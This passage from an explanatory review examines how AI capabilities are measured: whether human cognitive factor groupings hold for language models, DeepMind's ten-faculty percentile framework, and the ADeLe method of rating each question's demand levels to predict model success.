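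The models' stated confidence was also a poor guide to whether they were right. When a right answer and a wrong one were compared at random, the right one had the higher stated confidence 71% of the time for people and 57% for models, counting ties as half, where chance is 50%. When Hou and colleagues instead used the probabilities that the models gave to the two possible answers, the figure was 76% for the 41 models where they could do this for enough questions. The models had usable information about their own accuracy that they didn't put into words, so a profile based only on their statements would have underrated them.

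To test whether the five groups hold for models, the researchers compared correlations between tasks in the same group with correlations between tasks in different groups. In 345 people who had taken five of the tasks, two tasks from the same group correlated 0.16 higher on average than two from different groups. In the models, the difference was −0.02. For example, the correlation between digit span (repeating a list of digits) and the 2-back and 3-back tasks was 0.32 in people and 0.08 in models. But the 95% interval for the gap between 0.16 and −0.02 runs from −0.10 to 0.37, so this comparison doesn't establish that people and models differ.

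The second test was about prediction:

1. Leave out one family of models and summarize the general pattern in the rest by a single dimension.
2. Predict each task score of the missing family from its position on that dimension.
3. Predict the score again, this time also using the other tasks in the same group.
4. Repeat the procedure with tasks assigned to groups at random.

The psychological groups reduced the error by 3%, with an interval from −6% to 6%. Of all 600,600 possible groupings with the same group sizes, 15% reduced it at least as much. Hou and colleagues also simulated models with groups as distinct as those in people. In 97 of 100 simulations, the correct grouping did better than at least 95% of the alternatives, so the test could probably have detected groups that distinct.

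The main dimension was a general one that explained 39% of the variation and correlated at 0.80 with the logarithm of model size. The analysis also found a second dimension, but its composition changed when the researchers resampled the model families.

These results give no good reason to think the human groupings apply to the models, but adapting the tests to text may partly explain the results. In the word-list learning test, the list stayed visible, and the models "recalled" 13.5 of the 16 words in the first round, compared with 7.2 for people, and didn't improve with repetition. Digit span with the digits in view is likewise closer to copying than to remembering. If two memory tests no longer require memory, we shouldn't expect their scores to correlate as they do in people. The study also included only three reasoning models and no leading commercial models. Even so, an evaluator who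 gives a model a "working memory" score should first show that scores on the underlying tests correlate across models.

### Ten faculties on a human scale

At Google DeepMind, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, propose a profile that would show where an AI system stands among people on ten faculties. Eight are basic:

- perception
- generation, which means producing text, speech or actions
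- attention
- learning
- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition
- executive functions, such as planning and resisting impulses

The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

The system would do tasks of varying format and difficulty for each faculty. The tasks would stay private so that developers couldn't train on them, and an independent party would check both the tasks and the results. A representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education would do the same tasks under the same conditions. If the system outscored 620 of 1,000 people on the memory tasks, for example, it would be at the 62nd percentile for memory.

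Percentiles are easy to understand, but a row of them can mislead. A system above the human median on all ten faculties matches at least half the sample on each faculty separately. It does not follow that it matches half the people across all ten, although Burnell and colleagues say such a system can match the cognitive capabilities of at least half the sample. If the faculties were independent, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all ten (0.5¹⁰). Human abilities correlate, so the real proportion is higher, but such a system would still be far from an average person. Percentiles are also less informative at the top of the scale. In a sample of 1,000, only about ten people are above the 99th percentile, and once a system beats everyone, its percentile can't rise however much it improves.

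The framework deliberately covers what a system can do and leaves out how it does it, so evaluators can apply it to any kind of system without assuming, say, separate short-term and long-term memories. This works less well for reasoning. Under the framework's own definition, automatic pattern matching would not typically count as reasoning, and whether a system is pattern matching depends on how it gets its answers. Held-out tasks prevent a system from reciting answers, but it could still solve a new pipe problem with a familiar template. A high percentile for reasoning would therefore need support from altered items and control conditions.

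Burnell and colleagues also choose to test whole systems, including built-in tools, instead of the language model alone. They argue that companies often don't disclose how the parts work, that the parts may not be separable, and that results for the model alone wouldn't represent what people use. They acknowledge that this makes a model's apparent intelligence depend on the software around it, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. It can also change what a test measures. If a system looks up the date of a battle online, for example, the question tests its ability to search instead of its memory of history. They propose giving people the same tools, which makes the comparison fair, but to test memory the evaluator has to switch off search for both people and the system.

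The framework is still a plan, and its published profiles describe hypothetical systems. Burnell and colleagues consider existing benchmarks insufficient, partly because many are public and few cover faculties such as attention and metacognition. *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) announced a contest on Kaggle, a platform for data-science competitions, that offered $200,000 for new tests of learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. According to one entrant in *Kaggle AGI Progress 2026* (2026), the premise was that general benchmarks mix up recall and reasoning.

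*Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)* describes a test of executive functions that won its author and a partner a prize. *AI Slop Just Won $25,000 from DeepMind*, an opinion piece on nocode.tech, repeats a complaint that one of the top prizes went to "blatant AI slop", but the complaint is weak evidence about that entry. The prizes were for designing tests, so they don't show how any model compares with people. The winning tests still need a human baseline and evidence that they agree with other tests of the same faculty.

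### What a profile adds to a single score

A profile is worth building if its separate estimates explain something the overall score does not. Momentè, Suglia and colleagues (2025), in *Triangulating LLM Progress through Benchmarks, Games, and Cognitive Tests*, looked for evidence of this in fewer than ten downloadable models. They compared the models' results on two large question-answering benchmarks, a set of conversational games, and tests of 11 abilities. One of the games was Taboo, in which a player must get a partner to guess a word without using certain related words.

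The games separated the models more than the benchmarks did. Versions of Llama 3.3 and Qwen2.5 of about the same size scored similarly on benchmarks but very differently on several games. Tests of logical and causal reasoning correlated with both benchmarks and games, while tests of working memory and emotional intelligence correlated significantly only with games. If this pattern holds up, a working memory score would be useful alongside the benchmark average when choosing a model for long conversations.

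The evidence is thin, however, and Momentè and colleagues call this part of their analysis speculative. Testing 11 abilities against two kinds of outcome gives 22 correlations, and about one would be significant at the 5% level by chance. An ability's correlation with games may also be significant when its correlation with benchmarks is not, even if the two correlations hardly differ. A wide spread of scores doesn't make the games better tests either, since a game of pure luck would also spread out the models' scores.

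A strong general factor makes any profile harder to measure. What a profile adds is the differences between a model's scores, and a difference is less reliable than the scores themselves. For two scores with the same spread, its reliability is

(*r̄* − *r*₁₂)/(1 − *r*₁₂),

where *r̄* is the average reliability of the two scores and *r*₁₂ is the correlation between them. Suppose both scores have a reliability of 0.9. If they correlate at 0.3, the difference has a reliability of 0.86. If they correlate at 0.8, as scores with a strong general factor might, it drops to 0.5, and half of the apparent variation in the models' strengths and weaknesses is noise.

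Ranking models in general by a single score therefore loses little. A profile can help someone choose a model for a particular job, as Epoch's separate score for software engineering does. But Epoch splits its index by subject, and nobody has shown that a split by human faculties is equally useful. In CogBattery, knowing the grouping by human faculties did not reliably improve predictions.

The most informative differences in these studies came from testing the same model under two conditions. GPT-5's scores with and without a text description pointed to a problem with reading pictures, and the contrast between stated confidence and answer probabilities pointed to a problem with reporting confidence. Neither finding depends on the number of factors or on which other models the researchers included. A good profile would report such contrasts next to its ability estimates and list the tasks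 behind each estimate, so that a reader doesn't have to rely on a label like "working memory". To predict how the model will do on a new task, the reader would also need to know how much of each ability that task requires.

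## Rating what each question demands

In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) proposed a way to rate how much of each ability a single question requires. They call each rating a demand level and call the method ADeLe, short for "annotated demand levels". Nature published a revised version of the study on 1 April 2026, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026).

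The method has five steps:

1. Write 18 rubrics, one for each kind of demand, with levels from 0 to "5 and above" and three example items for each level.
2. Have a language model apply every rubric to every item.
3. Give the items to the model under test and record which ones it gets right.
4. For each kind of demand, find the level at which the model succeeds half the time. This is its ability.
5. Train a program to predict from an item's ratings whether the model will get it right.

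### The scales

Eleven of the rubrics cover cognitive abilities, such as logical reasoning, verbal comprehension and mind modelling (theory of mind), and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two cover things that make an item harder without requiring more of any ability. Atypicality is how unlikely it is that the item has appeared in books, tests or online, so it helps to account for contamination. Volume reflects how long a competent person would need to complete the item. Ten easy sums marked as one question have a higher volume than one easy sum, but they don't demand more quantitative reasoning. A separate rating, unguessability, is the chance that a guess will be wrong, which is 75% for a question with four options.

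According to *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions*, levels 1 to 5 on most of the knowledge scales stand for elementary school, middle school, high school, undergraduate study, and graduate study or beyond. As a rule of thumb for every scale, Zhou and colleagues estimated that roughly one person in 10^(*l* − 1) could answer a question at level *l*, which is one in 10 at level 2 and one in 1,000 at level 4. Because the rule is the same for every scale, a level 4 logic question should be as demanding as a level 4 chemistry question.

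They did not test the rule by giving the items to samples of people, and one of their examples contradicts it. They suggest that a false-belief puzzle like the one about John's cat may be at level 4 for mind modelling, but most five-year-olds can solve such puzzles. They also want the levels to be proportional to demand, so that level 4 is twice as demanding as level 2. Without human data, there is little reason to treat the levels as more than a rough ranking.

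### A language model as the rater

Zhou and colleagues collected 16,108 items from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks and had GPT-4o rate them all, which produced 289,944 ratings. People took 30 to 60 minutes to rate 50 items on one rubric, so rating everything by hand would have taken roughly 2,900 to 5,800 hours.

To check GPT-4o's work, five of the researchers rated 900 items, 50 for each rubric. Three of them rated each item independently, and the group discussed any item on which their ratings differed by two levels or more. They measured agreement with an index whose usual formula is

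1 − *s*²/2.92,

where *s*² is the variance of the ratings that an item received and 2.92 is the variance of ratings picked at random from the six levels. GPT-4o's agreement with the group's consensus averaged 0.86, and researchers usually regard anything above 0.7 as good. But two raters who always differed by one level would still score 0.83, so the result allows for errors of nearly a full level on a scale that has only six.

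Some errors were larger. For a multiple-choice question about the results of fertilization, GPT-4o rated the demand for knowledge of applied sciences at 4, while the researchers rated it at 0. All five human raters co-wrote the study, so their agreement doesn't show that outsiders would read the rubrics the same way. Nobody on the team had the knowledge to judge every item, and GPT-4o often has to rate problems it can't solve.

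GPT-4o was also one of the models under test. It might have given high ratings to the items it was likely to fail, which would make its own failures look predictable. In the supplement to the Nature version, Zhou and colleagues repeated the ratings with DeepSeek-V3, a model from another company. Predictions based on its ratings were almost as good, and GPT-4o was still the easiest model to predict. This is fairly strong evidence against a self-rating bias, though two language models may misjudge difficulty in the same ways.

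### Reading an ability off a curve

Llama-3.1-405B, a large model from Meta, shows how the method turns ratings into an ability. To measure its knowledge of natural science at level 4, Zhou and colleagues take the items with a 4 for natural science and nothing higher on any other scale. They do the same at the other levels, which leaves 3,785 of the 16,108 items. They then plot the model's success rate at each level and fit a logistic curve,

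*P*(right) = 1/(1 + exp(*s*(*d* − *a*))),

where *d* is the demand level, *s* is how steeply the curve falls and *a* is the level at which the model succeeds half the time. For Llama, *a* is 4.3. This doesn't mean that it can answer everything up to level 4.3. If *s* were 1, for example, it would get 79% right at level 3, 57% at level 4 and 33% at level 5.

Llama's average accuracy on the 3,785 items was 62%, but that figure depends on the mix of easy and hard items. If someone added 500 more copies of each of the 699 items at level 5, those items would make up about 99% of the test, and the average would fall to roughly Llama's accuracy at that level, which is below 40%. The curve would stay the same because the success rate at each level wouldn't change, so Llama's ability would still be 4.3. Unlike estimates from factor analysis or item response theory, this ability estimate also doesn't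 depend on which other models the researchers tested.

The estimate is less stable when the new items differ from the old ones. The items at level 5 for natural science may also be rated up to 5 for logic or volume. If someone added items rated 5 on several scales at once, Llama's success rate at that level would probably drop, and so would its estimated knowledge of natural science. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates depend on how the demands are correlated in the collection.

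The published abilities also differ from the 50% points, because Zhou and colleagues report the area under each curve. They do this to avoid negative abilities, since some weak models fail more than half the items even at the lowest levels and their curves would cross 50% below zero. For a curve that crosses 50% at 4.3, the area is also 4.3 if *s* is 1, but 5.1 if *s* is 0.3. The area therefore exaggerates ability when the curve is flat, and the curves for social-science knowledge were among the flattest.

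### Comparing a profile with an item

Zhou and colleagues give a small example of how a profile can explain a failure. A model has abilities (1, 2, 4, 2), and an item has demand levels (0, 4, 1, 0). For each ability, the last row of the table shows the chance of success if only that ability mattered, calculated with a formula from the supplement, 1/(1 + exp(demand − ability)).

| | Ability A | Ability B | Ability C | Ability D |
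|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's ability | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Item's demand level | 0 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Difference | +1 | −2 | +3 | +2 |
| Chance of success | 73% | 12% | 95% | 88% |

The model falls two levels short on ability B, so Zhou and colleagues predict that it will fail and name B as the reason. They could also ask what would happen if the model's level on B rose to 5 or if someone rewrote the item to demand less of B.

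The prediction depends on whether strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another. If the model has to meet all four demands independently, its chance of success is 0.73 × 0.12 × 0.95 × 0.88, or about 7%. The supplement instead tries several kinds of average, including the geometric mean. Here that is the fourth root of the product, or 52%, which doesn't predict failure. On the real data, the geometric mean gave probabilities that were off by about 21 percentage points on average. It did better at ranking items by how likely the model was to succeed on them.

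### What "reasoning" benchmarks demand

A good test of an ability has items at many levels of that ability and demands little else. Few of the 20 benchmarks meet both conditions. The Civil Service Examination benchmark is meant to measure logical reasoning, but its items also make considerable demands on almost every other scale. TimeQA, a test of reasoning about when events happened, covers only a narrow range of difficulty. Most items in the collection are rated 0 for mind modelling and for spatial reasoning.

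The Nature supplement extends the analysis to benchmarks that researchers often cite when they argue about whether language models reason.

| Benchmark | Typical level of reasoning demands | What else makes it hard |
|---|---|---|
| SVAMP (elementary word problems) | about 1 | very little |
| MATH500 (competition mathematics) | 2 to 3 | mathematical knowledge |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | about 3 | expert knowledge |
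| Big-Bench Extra Hard (mixed tasks) | 3 to 4 | volume and atypicality |
| USAMO 2025 (olympiad proofs) | 4 to 5 | mathematical knowledge, volume and atypicality |

A single model can therefore seem to reason well on one benchmark and badly on another. A 14-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek trained on the output of its reasoning model R1 was almost perfect on GSM8K, but got 62% on the easy half of the OlymMATH benchmark and 13% on the hard half. Most items in the easy half have reasoning demands of about 3, and most in the hard half about 4. If the model's ability lies between 3 and 4, it should do much worse on the hard half.

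Cambridge Judge Business School presents this as resolving a long-running debate, and concludes that AI can reason "but only to a point". It does settle some of the apparent contradictions, but not the dispute over letter strings. Greater reasoning demands can't explain why GPT-3 failed with shuffled alphabets, because people's scores held up.

The supplement also covers the four puzzles in *The Illusion of Thinking*. Their reasoning demands mostly stay between 2 and 4, while volume varies much more, and Zhou and colleagues attribute the models' collapse on larger puzzles mainly to volume. This fits the evidence that small errors build up over hundreds of moves. But a volume rating only measures how long a task is, so it doesn't explain why models fail at long tasks.

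### Size and reasoning training

Zhou and colleagues profiled 15 models: six from OpenAI, five from Meta's Llama family, and four that DeepSeek had trained on R1's output. Knowledge depended mostly on model size. Reasoning training was associated with higher scores for logical and quantitative reasoning, for picking out relevant information and, more surprisingly, for mind modelling. These gains appeared even in a DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters. In both the Llama and DeepSeek families, the largest model was only slightly better than the second-largest.

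The mind-modelling result comes from only about 300 items. The reasoning models could also write up to 16,384 tokens per answer, while the others were limited to 2,000. The shorter limit may have cut off some long solutions, so part of the gap in reasoning could come from an auxiliary demand. Giving all the models the same limit would show how large that part is.

### Predicting single answers

Zhou and colleagues train a random forest, a program that combines many decision trees, to predict whether a model will get an item right. It learns from the item's 19 ratings and the model's past results. They use AUROC, the measure Desai and colleagues used for benchmarks, to measure how well it ranks successes above failures. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

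The table averages the results over the 15 models, giving more weight to the more accurate ones. All the figures come from the Nature version except the last row, which is from the 2025 preprint.

| Basis of the prediction | New items from known tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 19 ratings | 0.838 | 0.811 | 0.747 |
| The six most useful ratings | 0.811 | 0.784 | 0.742 |
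| Atypicality, volume and unguessability | 0.742 | 0.701 | 0.644 |
| GPT-4o's rating of difficulty from 1 to 5 | 0.729 | 0.704 | 0.699 |
| A Llama model trained on the questions' text | 0.840 | 0.788 | 0.692 |

On known tasks, the ratings predict success no better than a language model trained to predict it from the text of the question. They do better than that model when the material is new, which is when a prediction is most useful. The predicted probabilities differed from the real success rates by an average of about 2 percentage points on new tasks and 4 on new benchmarks. A company could use such predictions to pass a question to a stronger model, or to a person, when the first model is likely to fail.

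The other rows make the detailed profile look less important. On new benchmarks, six ratings did almost as well as 19. Asking GPT-4o how difficult each question was gave 0.699, and the rubrics improved on that single rating by only about 0.05. The three ratings unrelated to ability were also well above chance, so part of the predictive power comes from how long, unusual or guessable the questions are.

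Microsoft's *ADeLe* reports that the method predicts performance on new tasks with about 88% accuracy for models such as GPT-4o. That figure matches GPT-4o's AUROC of 0.88 in the preprint, but that score is for new items from known tasks. On new benchmarks, GPT-4o's AUROC fell to 0.83, and the AUROC for OpenAI's reasoning model o1 fell from 0.85 to 0.71. AUROC also isn't the percentage of correct predictions. A program that always predicted success for o1 would be right 84% of the time, because o1 answered 84% of the items correctly, but its AUROC would be 0.5.

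### Whether a shortfall causes the failure

Zhou and colleagues say that comparing demands with abilities explains what causes success and failure. However, their data are correlational, and many of the demands rise together. The rating for forming new concepts correlates above 0.8 with two of the others. If a model fails items rated high for both logic and mathematical knowledge, we can't tell from its failures alone which of the two it lacked.

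An experiment could separate them. Researchers would choose chemistry questions that the model gets wrong and that are rated 4 for natural-science knowledge and no more than 2 for anything else. They would then add the missing chemical fact to each question. If lack of knowledge caused the failures, the model should now get most of the questions right. As a control, they would add a true but irrelevant fact of the same length to another copy of each question.

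The scales also come largely from research on people and animals, and may leave out what makes a question hard for a machine. ADeLe is less exposed to this problem than a battery based on human groupings, because it doesn't assume that models good at one reasoning task will be good at others. It still assumes that the ratings cover whatever affects success, but GPT-4 did much worse on digit matrices when Lewis and Mitchell moved the gap without changing the problem's logic. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that two similar wordings of a question would typically get the same ratings even if a model answers them differently.

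The most useful ratings also differ between model families. Logical reasoning was the second most useful rating for predicting the Llama models but was not in the top ten for the DeepSeek models. Such rankings are unstable when ratings are correlated, so the difference may not reflect how the models work, but it is a reason to check the predictions again for every new kind of model.

### Models beyond the top of the scale

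The scales stop at "5 and above", and the collection has very few good items that belong well above 5. On some scales o1, one of the best models of 2024, still succeeded more than half the time at level 5, so the items are too easy to show where its success rate falls to 50%. To fit a curve, Zhou and colleagues assume that every model's success rate drops to zero at an imaginary level 20. Any estimate of ability well above 5 therefore depends heavily on that assumption. The models of late 2026 are far stronger than o1, so on many of these scales estimates of their abilities would be little more than guesses.

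Zhou and colleagues propose a second set of rubrics, running from 5 to "10 and above", for the items now at the top. The old ratings would keep their meaning, but the rule of thumb about people would soon stop working. Level 10 would mean one person in a billion, or about eight people alive today. The rule also gives no level to a conjecture that no person has proved, and AI systems have now proved several of these. Ratings that high would need another basis, such as how much computing a fixed model needs to find a solution.

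In *Recent progress on the science of evaluations*, one of the study's co-authors hopes to extend the method from abilities to propensities, meaning what a system tends to do rather than what it can do. That would require a new kind of scale, because the present levels reflect how few people could answer a question correctly, and questions about a tendency, such as a taste for risk, have no correct answer.
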